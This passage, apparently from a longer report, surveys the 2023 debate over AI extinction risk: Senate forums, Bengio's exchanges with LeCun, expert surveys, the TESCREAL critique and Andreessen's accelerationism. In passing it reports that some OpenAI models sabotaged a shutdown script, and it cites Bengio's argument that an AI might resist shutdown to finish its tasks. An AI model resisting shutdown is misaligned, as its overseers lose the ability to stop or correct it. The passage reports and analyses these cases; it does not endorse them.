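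The December forum's guest list was similarly mixed. According to the US Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included Bengio, Bourgon and a co-founder of Anthropic, but also Martin Casado, a partner in Andreessen's investment firm, and Janet Haven, who ran Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology.

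Bengio mentioned Turing only when naming his Turing Award. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. He said he had collected the arguments against worrying and would like to find them convincing. One was that a developer could unplug a dangerous system. He replied that the system might be so profitable in the short term that its owner would refuse, or that an unscrupulous owner might have ordered the dangerous behaviour. He therefore wanted a regulator to hold an off-switch and developers to prove that a powerful system was safe, as drug companies must for a new medicine.

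Bourgon says he told the senators present that the next general AI systems would be different, and that the government couldn't use "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years". He had the closest ties to Yudkowsky of any participant, and his written case for expecting humanity to lose control was the starkest of the day.

The sceptics thought the whole subject had been inflated. In a heading of her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Omaar dismissed as misleading the claim that AI developers are "playing God". She attacked the phrase "God-like AI", which had appeared in the title of a newspaper article by the investor Ian Hogarth that Russell cited in July. Ng called AI a general-purpose technology with many beneficial uses. He had taught machine learning to a very large number of people and helped found Google's deep-learning group, so his presence made it awkward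 to tell the senators that the experts agreed.

Schumer's summary was broad enough to appeal to different sides of the debate. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said that AI "poses both immediate and long-term risks" if left unchecked, and that competition among open-source developers could help with safety under certain conditions. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than the public warnings. In Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that the organisers were looking at "five or six" bills, which he did not name.

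### LeCun's dissent

LeCun was the hardest person for advocates to explain, because he too had won the Turing Award, which they cited as evidence of authority. On the day the extinction statement appeared, he wrote that nobody had a design for even "dog-level AI" and that discussing how to make it safe was premature until someone did. In June he told the BBC that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

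He mainly argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He thought humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers need not build it into a machine. Engineers could instead give AI systems objectives that include safety constraints and improve the systems by trial and error, as they did with jet engines.

Bengio answered part of this in his December statement. He argued that a machine could come into conflict with people without hating them or wanting power for its own sake, if staying in operation helped it do what someone had asked. He also doubted that trial and error would be enough, since people usually close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and one failure of a very capable system might be irreversible. The two men therefore disagree about how safety engineering will go, particularly whether early failures will be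 small enough to learn from, and an award for inventing neural networks doesn't settle that disagreement.

Bengio could have told senators more about LeCun's views. In July he told them that all three laureates had shortened their estimates of when human-level AI might arrive, and in December he cited all three for a range of a few years to a few decades. He did not mention in either paper that LeCun rejected the conclusion Bengio and Hinton drew, so a senator who read only those papers could have thought that the three agreed about the danger.

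LeCun also had an interest in the outcome. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away powerful models, and Bengio told the July hearing that governments should stop companies from releasing more of them. LeCun had made his argument about dominance in print as early as 2019, but he had worked for Meta since 2013, so the early date doesn't show that his argument was independent of his job. Altman and Amodei are open to the same suspicion, because their companies might have gained from licensing. Hinton and Bengio had less to gain, which is one reason advocates preferred to quote them.

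In July, Bengio responded to the fact that experts disagreed by quoting Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about effective altruism and AI, to the effect that nobody would let a plane take off if experts disagreed this much about whether it would land. The comparison has some force, because those who think the plane will land have to be very confident before their opinion makes the flight acceptable. But it works only if the disagreement is reasonable. Few technologies would ever be used if a handful of worried experts could block any of them, and LeCun thought that the worries about AI were unreasonable.

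### Builders and forecasters

Another objection is that understanding neural networks does not make Hinton and Bengio good at predicting the future. Hinton's record gives this some support. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists were still in demand in 2023. After Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, advocates and politicians began to introduce his warnings as those of a Nobel laureate, although the prize was for his work on neural networks, not his forecasts.

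Professional forecasters were much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, estimated various risks and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

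The superforecasters' record on AI is not good either. They gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems did so that July. The specialists also underestimated progress, but by less. Bengio's admission that he had been caught off-guard similarly shows that he is a fallible forecaster, but also that he erred by expecting too little progress.

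Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Hinton's endorsement is stronger evidence for some steps of the argument, such as the claim that AI can become very capable, than for others, and a list of signatures does not show this difference.

### Whether the fringe persuaded the professors

Critics could accept these scientists' credentials and still say they had merely adopted an idea from the rationalists. There is some evidence of contact between the two groups. In his July testimony, Bengio thanked Hendrycks and many others for feedback, and his December statement links to a list of policy ideas published by Open Philanthropy. The phrase "alignment problem", which he explained to the senators, came into general use through the AI safety community.

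In Bengio's account, the AI safety literature helped to change his mind, but only after the new chatbots had given him a reason to take it seriously. In an August 2023 blog post on the psychology of researchers facing catastrophic risk, he described how the chatbots had overturned his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He then began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable. He also thought he had been short-sighted to assume that his research was too far from human abilities for the dangers to matter.

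An earlier letter makes this account more credible. In January 2015 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the Future of Life Institute's mild appeal for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". By 2023 they had been in contact with the institute, and presumably with its ideas, for eight years, but none had spent that time warning the public about extinction. If contact with the fringe were enough to produce the belief, all three should have adopted it, and sooner. Hinton and Bengio adopted it after the models' capabilities changed, while LeCun saw the same models and did not.

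Bengio's account of his own change of mind could be wrong, since he had every reason to prefer one in which he followed the evidence. Hinton and Bengio have also been colleagues for decades, so the second conversion is weaker evidence than the first. By Goldman's test, though, Bengio still adds evidence unless he merely copied others. To show that he did, a critic would have to show that he would have endorsed whatever the rationalists told him, and his eight years of indifference suggest that he would not have.

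### Asking the researchers who signed nothing

A survey can include some of the people who declined to sign an open letter. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the largest such survey. In the autumn of 2023 it contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered to pay them for answering. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, released in January 2024, reports the results from 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those contacted.

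The survey assigned respondents at random to different versions of the question about extinction:

| Outcome in question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |
| The same as the first outcome, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The typical respondent was an optimist who saw a small chance of disaster, which fits neither Ng's view that the fears were overhyped nor the more desperate warnings.

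The table also gives a reason for caution. The group asked about extinction from a loss of control over AI gave a higher median than the group asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more probable. The answers about timing differed even more. Respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. Researchers with stable, carefully worked-out views would not give dates almost seventy years apart in answer to such similar questions.

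During 2023, several advocates said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They were relying on the 2022 edition of the survey. Only 162 of its 738 respondents had answered the question that produced that figure.

Critics also objected to who ran the survey. Grace had long belonged to the rationalist community, and AI Impacts had developed with support from MIRI and received funding from Open Philanthropy. In January 2024, *Scientific American* ran a critical article whose headline claimed that the survey exaggerated apocalyptic risks. These ties are a sensible reason to inspect the wording and the sample, but a less persuasive reason to discard the answers, because the respondents were mostly ordinary machine-learning researchers and the organisers published results that did not help their cause.

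The low response rate is a more serious problem, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. But even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 6 per cent of all those contacted would still have given at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction. That would be a small minority, but far too many people for a few mailing lists to account for. AI Impacts published a later survey in September 2026, after all the decisions in the seven cases.

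### Effects on governments

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the clearest official repetition of the warning on 13 September 2023, when she read out the extinction statement in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She attributed it to leading AI developers, academics and experts, repeating the appeal to authority along with the claim. She then proposed an international panel on AI, similar to the one that assesses climate science. But a speech is weaker evidence of the statement's influence than a law, and the Commission had proposed its main AI legislation in April 2021, two years before anyone signed the statement.

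Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body, which could audit them and demand tests before release. This is close to what Bengio and Russell had asked for in July, but the framework does not mention extinction or cite any scientist.

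The senators also had other reasons for wanting licensing. Altman had recommended a licensing agency to the same subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement. At the July hearing, Blumenthal already listed licences among the ideas on which he saw agreement, and he and Hawley said that Congress had failed to control social media companies and must not fail again. Blumenthal had probably settled on the policy before the witnesses spoke, though they may well have strengthened his resolve, since he repeated their images and praised their standing.

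The two senators held a hearing on legislation on 12 September but did not call the scientists back. Tech Policy Press lists the witnesses as a law professor, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia and the vice chair of Microsoft. Schumer's group ended its work in May 2024 with a policy roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence and left the regulatory details to committees. Congress did not enact the licensing scheme, and by the end of 2025 no federal statute required developers to test frontier models for the dangers that Bengio and Russell had described.

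## The TESCREAL argument: AI ethics scholars and the charge of eugenic roots

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper arguing that language models assemble plausible text without understanding it, and that the rush to build larger ones was doing harm. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, distanced themselves from the letter in a statement published on 31 March 2023 by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after she lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

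They wrote that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary, and that such risks were the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". They called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation, broadly aligned with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. This is an argument from origins. They also claimed that academics enjoying the AI boom were "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", but they cited no grants or dates in the statement to support this.

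Eugenics comes up only in a footnote. The letter had listed eugenics and human cloning among dangerous practices that society had managed to halt, and the four authors objected that eugenics was "a very real and harmful practice" and not merely a "potentially catastrophic" one. The complaint about wording is fair, but the letter's drafters were citing eugenics as something rightly stopped.

Readers can support most of the statement without accepting the claim about longtermism. The authors objected to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for machine-made media. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed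 campaign citing their research*, Reuters quoted Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

### From a draft to a journal

Gebru was already working on a longer version of the argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction. Torres had spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. In January 2023 Torres opened a Truthdig series, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023), with an essay about an email Nick Bostrom sent in 1996. The email contained a racial slur and a claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom apologised for it in January 2023.

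Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL because they kept having to explain that a given person was a transhumanist, had taken part in the extropian movement and also had ties to effective altruism, and they wanted one name for the whole cluster. Both used it on social media, and reporters picked it up within weeks. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published on 15 June, Torres (2023) lists the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* among outlets that had used or investigated the word. Marc Andreessen had for a while described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile.

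The paper was not published until April 2024, when it appeared in *First Monday*, a journal about the internet. For about a year, people argued over a thesis whose full evidence they could not read, and at least one published rebuttal preceded Torres's essay.

### The argument step by step

Gebru and Torres begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies have promised to build it safely, but they don't agree on what it is. Engineers can test a system built for a defined job because the job determines what counts as failure, but they have no comparable set of tests for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore ask why so many people treat building AGI as an obvious goal.

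Gebru and Torres answer that the values behind much of this ambition are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Like them, Jaiswal (2025) divides that tradition into two waves in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. First-wave eugenicists tried to change the population over generations by influencing who had children. The second wave followed the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s. Its supporters hoped to alter individuals directly, and later included nanotechnology and AI among the possible tools.

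Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. In a public conversation with Gebru in July 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said transhumanists reasoned that if technology can produce the best possible human, we might as well go on to produce something better than a human. Torres called transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. The other six ideologies either developed from it or share members and aims with it.

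| Ideology | Central idea | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically enhance human beings. | Bostrom, a transhumanist, wrote *Superintelligence*. |
| Extropianism | Human beings should overcome their limits, including death. | Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in its mailing list. |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon improve themselves far beyond human ability. | The idea builds on Good's "intelligence explosion". |
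| Cosmism (modern) | Our descendants should colonise space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel, its leading advocate, popularised the term AGI. |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better. | Yudkowsky's forum made AI risk a central subject. |
| Effective altruism | People should find the most effective ways of doing good. | Its donors paid for AI safety work. |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority. | AGI could decide whether that future goes well. |

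The next step in the argument concerns the founders and investors behind AI companies. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind, and Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were early investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk and others founded OpenAI the following year, saying they wanted AGI to benefit everyone. Some OpenAI staff later left to start Anthropic. Gebru described this as a cycle in which the same people promise utopia, panic about apocalypse and start another company.

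She is therefore criticizing both the companies and the people who warn about them. Torres explained that accelerationists and doomers mostly want the same future, in which people merge with machines and spread through space, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

Gebru and Torres conclude that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes have survived along with the ideology, and that its followers build systems that harm marginalised groups while using the language of safety to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers stop pursuing AGI and work on defined tasks, with safety tests suited to those tasks.

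That recommendation is much closer to what the pause letter's supporters wanted than the tone of the dispute suggests. Stuart Russell also told senators that developers should have to prove their systems safe, and Malo Bourgon wanted an international coalition to refrain from building smarter-than-human machines. A rule against systems too general to test would probably stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's main projects.

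### Documented links and family resemblances

The historical link at the start of the argument is sound. Huxley was a eugenicist who promoted transhumanism, and he saw it as a way to improve the species. But this link may be weak evidence about people forty or sixty years later. Most of the young people who joined effective altruism after 2010 had probably never read Huxley, and many joined to help pay for malaria nets.

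Torres replies that transhumanism is still eugenics, of a kind that philosophers call "liberal" because parents or patients, rather than the state, would make the choices. Whether that is right depends largely on how eugenics is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) points out that the literal meaning, "good birth", suggests an aim that any prospective parent might share, while the history includes forced sterilisation and mass murder. Critics of Torres can fairly say that choosing an enhancement for oneself has little in common with those crimes. But the historian Diane Paul warned in 2007 that defining eugenics by coercion alone lets enthusiasts for new reproductive technology dismiss the history too easily. Many eugenicists, including some in Britain, preferred persuasion to force.

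The links between the 1990s mailing list and AI safety, and between the early believers in AGI and DeepMind, are also on record. These links are the strongest part of the case. When Legg and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010, AGI was a disreputable subject with no obvious market, so the belief that it would transform the world explains much of why anyone tried to build it.

The same explanation is weaker for the spending that followed ChatGPT. The Stochastic Parrots authors themselves called the race to build larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Profit and ideology can both be causes, but a company that hopes to sell a product to every office in the world has a reason to build it whether or not it shares Huxley's ideas. By 2023 Google, Microsoft and Meta were all spending heavily. To show that eugenic ideas still drive the race, proponents of the TESCREAL argument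 would have to identify decisions that these companies would not have made for money alone.

Anthropic has financial ties to effective altruism, but Gebru oversimplified them when she said that most of its funding came from Sam Bankman-Fried. His companies invested about $500 million in 2022, which was most of what Anthropic had raised by then, but Google and others had put in large sums by the time she spoke. The $500 million also bought shares, which the administrators of his bankrupt exchange later sold at a profit. Gebru also said that Musk announced his own AI company the day after the pause letter, but he had incorporated it earlier that March and announced it in July.

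Elsewhere the argument rests on resemblance. When Torres said that effective altruists want to do the most good possible, Gebru answered that "20th century eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible". The comparison is weak because the people who abolished slavery and built sewers wanted this too. Her comparison of the bundle to a secular religion is weak for the same reason, since members of many political movements hope to save the world and some of them are right about what threatens it.

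The claim about surviving prejudice falls somewhere in between. Torres collected real statements, such as Bostrom's email and leading longtermists' citations of Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*. These are good evidence about the people who made them. But to show that eugenics made such attitudes widespread among people building AGI, someone would have to measure the attitudes in that group and compare it with, say, other software engineers, because an industry made up largely of wealthy men might have these attitudes without inheriting them from any doctrine.

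### What would follow about extinction

Even if every link from Huxley to the newest AI laboratory holds, the genealogy matters to extinction risk only if the argument for that risk relies on something taken from eugenics or longtermism. It might do so in two places.

The longtermist argument for reducing extinction risk depends on the value of the far future. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could eventually live in the reachable universe. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would save 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, more than a hundred million times the Earth's present population. Almost any sacrifice now would then be worthwhile, however unlikely the danger. Gebru says that someone gave her an argument of this kind more than ten years earlier, and she found it ridiculous.

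The warnings of 2023 mostly didn't use that premise. A person who sees a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive expects 400 million deaths on average, without counting future people. That estimate may be far too high, but lowering it requires showing that the machines are less capable or easier to control than the person thinks. Rejecting longtermism would change how much a government should give up to reduce a very small risk, and how it should weigh that risk against poverty or discrimination, but not how large the risk is.

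The other candidate is the idea of intelligence. People who worry about superintelligence often write as if minds could be ranked on one scale, and early intelligence testing was closely tied to eugenics. As recently as 2023, when Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, they first took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement by 52 psychologists that also defended claims about racial differences in IQ. If general intelligence is a confused idea, then some predictions about superintelligence are confused too. This objection is serious, and it doesn't depend on the history. It also doesn't refute Norbert Wiener's argument, which never required machines to have general intelligence.

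The paper's point about testing may even strengthen the warning, because nobody can show that a general system is safe if it cannot be tested adequately. Developers would answer that they can test a general model for particular dangers, as Anthropic did with biological weapons, but passing such tests is little evidence of safety from dangers that nobody thought to test for.

Gebru said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the scientists whom advocates cited most, had not been in the bundle. She suggested that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, and that Hinton was connected through his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She wondered whether scientists take up such beliefs because they want to feel important. That would be a debunking explanation if she could support it, but she offered it as a guess. Torres had just recalled that, years earlier, longtermists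 had found it "such a struggle" to convince people like Hinton and Bengio about superintelligence, which fits poorly with the idea that one conversation with Tegmark converted Bengio.

Gebru had reason to be angry with Hinton. She said he had told CNN that her concerns about language models were "minuscule" compared with his. He actually said they were not "as existentially serious", which is milder but still ranks her concerns below his. Her complaint was about attention and was unrelated to the TESCREAL bundle.

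### Critics of the bundle

The most common criticism is that Gebru and Torres treat people who disagree with one another as one movement. In June 2023, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called their argument a conspiracy theory and said it grouped philosophies with incompatible tenets. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later joked, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." These critics are defending their own side, but scholars with no stake in the movements have made a similar point. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of assumptions about AGI, names Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

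The fullest reply was Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label has a use. Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both think that machines will soon remake the world and that intelligence descended from ours should spread across the stars. An outsider who doesn't know this will find their quarrel hard to follow. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share a belief in elections that a medieval peasant would notice immediately.

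Brennan says that Torres seldom distinguishes between sharing the background of a conversation and sharing a creed. Many effective altruists accept the case for worrying about AI but reject transhumanism. According to Brennan, people who worry about AI think it is likely to arrive soon and could well be lethal, and few devote their lives to a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Brennan argues that Torres disagrees with them about this factual question: "The philosophy doesn’t really enter into it."

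This goes too far, since anyone choosing between preventing a possible extinction and relieving poverty that certainly exists needs some philosophy. Brennan is more persuasive about the policy. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so people don't need longtermist premises to want to stop. However, Brennan responds almost exclusively to Torres, explaining that Torres has written far more, and says little about eugenics or Gebru's argument that general systems can't be tested.

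Gebru and Torres had anticipated part of the criticism. In their July 2023 conversation, Torres said that an effective altruist or a longtermist need not be a utilitarian, and Gebru said that the later movements in the acronym need not be transhumanist. She said they had grouped the movements because the members "all go to the same conferences". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is sympathetic to the paper, also cautions that not everyone associated with an ideology holds all the views described. The thesis is more believable with these qualifications, as a claim about overlapping social circles, but a senator could then learn rather little from it about any particular witness. When the philosopher Seth Lazar called the theory "highly polemical" in 2026, Torres replied that this was "in the eye of the beholder".

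### Widely reported, rarely legislated

The argument spread through the press. Time described it in a profile of Gebru, and over the next year or so it appeared in *Prospect*, *Le Monde* and *Charlie Hebdo*. A looser version reached readers who never saw the acronym. An essay on Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, warned readers about "wealthy futurists" preoccupied with Mars and urged them to "recognize the ideologies driving what we are being told".

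Legislators seem to have made almost no use of the TESCREAL argument. None of the laws, vetoes and orders in the seven cases contains the word TESCREAL or the claim that the extinction warning has eugenic roots. No committee in Washington or London is known to have questioned a witness about either. The thousands of pages of public submissions to inquiries in these years may well include a stray mention, but no committee is known to have based a finding on one.

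When AI ethics scholars spoke to officials, they generally talked about subjects other than the TESCREAL argument. Bender told a congressional roundtable on the workplace in September 2023 that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term and that lawmakers would do better to think about automation. The following month Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, asked a House subcommittee for a privacy law limiting the data companies collect. At Chuck Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios, where an attack on the subject's origins would have fitted the agenda, Janet Haven argued that regulating existing harms was the best way to prepare for worse ones.

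The AI ethics scholars may have judged, sensibly, that a legislator can act on a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition but can do little about Julian Huxley's eugenics. Some in their camp did complain to reporters about effective altruist money in Washington, but that complaint doesn't depend on the eugenic history. The AI Now Institute later criticised talk of AGI for its effects, which a government can check, arguing that it "gives governments an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems do damage.

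The first of the three signs of influence is therefore missing, and the second is present in one case. On 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. "Stochastic Parrots" had called for very similar documentation, but it did so before the acronym TESCREAL existed, and artists and publishers also wanted to know whether companies had used their work. Those reasons are enough to explain the law, so the third sign is missing too.

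## Andreessen and the accelerationists: the charge of a cult

Marc Andreessen attacked the origins of the extinction warning because he wanted fewer rules for AI companies. He co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm posted his 7,000-word essay, "Why AI will save the world", on its website on 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he told a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington".

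### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrowed his account of regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists supplied the moral case, and the bootleggers got a day without legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

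Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. The Baptists frighten politicians into acting, but companies know and care more about a law's details, so the law ends up protecting the companies. Economists call this regulatory capture. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and left them bigger. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the big banks lobbied hard against much of Dodd-Frank, and their later growth doesn't show that they wanted the law.

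The model also has no bearing on whether the Baptists are right, as Andreessen acknowledges. He says sincere campaigners provide cover for profiteers "even when the Baptists are right", and that he should therefore consider the arguments on their merits.

On the merits, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, has not evolved to fight for survival, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This resembles Yann LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. But Norbert Wiener's and Yoshua Bengio's arguments don't depend on the machine being alive. The draughts program Wiener discussed had no desires, yet it beat the man who wrote it. Andreessen also says that people control AI, but that is the point in dispute.

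His other objection, which is better, is to ask what would falsify the extinction hypothesis and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Advocates had few good answers in 2023, but researchers have since tested parts of the argument. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a safety group, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down in the middle of a series of maths problems. The models may have done this only because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks, but that is roughly the mechanism Bengio described to the Senate. Such a test can show whether one step towards extinction happens, but not that AI will kill everyone.

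### The scientists, the professionals and the cult

Andreessen then questions the Baptists' motives, which he says he normally wouldn't do. He offers a different explanation for each group that warns of extinction.

Andreessen accuses the scientists and executives who say AI might kill everyone of boasting. When Robert Oppenheimer agonised over the atomic bomb, John von Neumann is supposed to have replied that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen thinks this explains why people who give such warnings go on building and funding AI. The suspicion is reasonable about Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, but it doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google a month earlier. Andreessen knew Hinton had left, since he links to a newspaper story about it.

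Andreessen accuses safety researchers and AI ethicists of raising alarms for money. He says they are "paid to be doomers" and that anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading panic is "probably a Bootlegger". He gives no amounts or dates for the funding, and one of his links leads to a Stanford report that covers AI's progress as well as its risks. If a salary discredits someone's opinion of AI, it discredits most people who know about the subject, including the engineers Andreessen calls heroes at the end.

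Andreessen says that "AI risk" has become a cult, with rich donors who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried. He places it among the thousands of cults that California has produced, including the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. To argue that it is an apocalypse cult, he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society, and inserts AI into the definition in square brackets.

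The definition of a millenarian movement partly fits the rationalists, many of whom expected AI to transform everything soon. But in such a movement the faithful expect to survive into a purified world, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, including himself. Andreessen deals with this difference by suggesting that believers would at least be "acknowledged to have been correct all along". Read that loosely, the definition could also apply to people who warned of nuclear war.

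The best evidence for the cult charge is a LessWrong essay that Andreessen links to but doesn't discuss. In it, a former researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, described psychological breakdowns in the circle around the institute, including her own. Such an account is a good reason to worry about the people in a small group, and perhaps to distrust beliefs they held mainly because their friends did. But it doesn't help explain why more than a third of the machine-learning researchers surveyed later in 2023 saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

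These three explanations let Andreessen dismiss any warning. If builders are boasting, professionals are paid and amateurs are in a cult, a reader could never learn of a real danger from anyone. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, wrote that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to do that, and objected only to the argument. He noticed that Andreessen never applied it to himself, although Andreessen gets paid more the more AI succeeds. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its models away and had much to lose from limits on doing so.

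Andreessen also offers a different history of the warning. When he says that the present panic about AI is not the first, he links to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, an article that mocks technological alarm. The article presents Wiener as the original doomer, credits him with laying the foundations of the current boom, and says he "no doubt influenced" the scientists worrying today. It also describes the reply from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program. Samuel insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. Andreessen was repeating Samuel's side of an argument between scientists that was more than sixty years old.

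### The manifesto's enemies

Four months later, on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he turned from criticising people to criticising ideas. He declares "We have enemies", then explains that they are bad ideas rather than bad people. He says that a campaign against technology has demoralised society for sixty years under such names as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

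Andreessen dismisses these ideas because of their origins, calling them "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". This is wrong about existential risk, a term popularized by Nick Bostrom, whose early associates on the extropian mailing list leaned libertarian. Andreessen also says that the precautionary principle, which favours restraint when a new technology might do serious harm, "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power". Legal historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution in the 1970s. Even if his history were right, it wouldn't settle whether to take precautions with AI.

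A columnist in Fortune (2023), who liked techno-optimism, complained that Andreessen had dismissed every position between his own and the opposite extreme. Ideas such as risk management needn't prevent progress and could help direct it. Andreessen leaves no room for this because he believes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that such preventable deaths are "a form of murder". He doesn't estimate how many lives AI would save or how long a safety test would delay it.

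The manifesto lists more than fifty "patron saints" in place of references. One is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who helped write the Fascist manifesto of 1919, and Andreessen paraphrases a passage of his about violence and beauty. Some opponents traced techno-optimism to fascism on this evidence, making the same mistake Andreessen had made about Communism.

Other critics called Andreessen's own views a faith. Disconnect's *The religion of techno-optimism* refers to the "prophets" of techno-optimism. Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) focuses more on where he got his ideas, and concludes that he was expressing "the collective wisdom of those around him as much as his own thoughts". Answering a similar accusation by Émile Torres, Ozy Brennan wrote "I’m all for religion" if working together for a better world is enough to make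 one. Either side could give that answer.

### Effective accelerationism

Two pseudonymous accounts on X, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, are at the top of the list of saints. The people behind them started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022 and named it as a joke on effective altruism. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified "Beff Jezos" as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and was starting a company to make AI chips.

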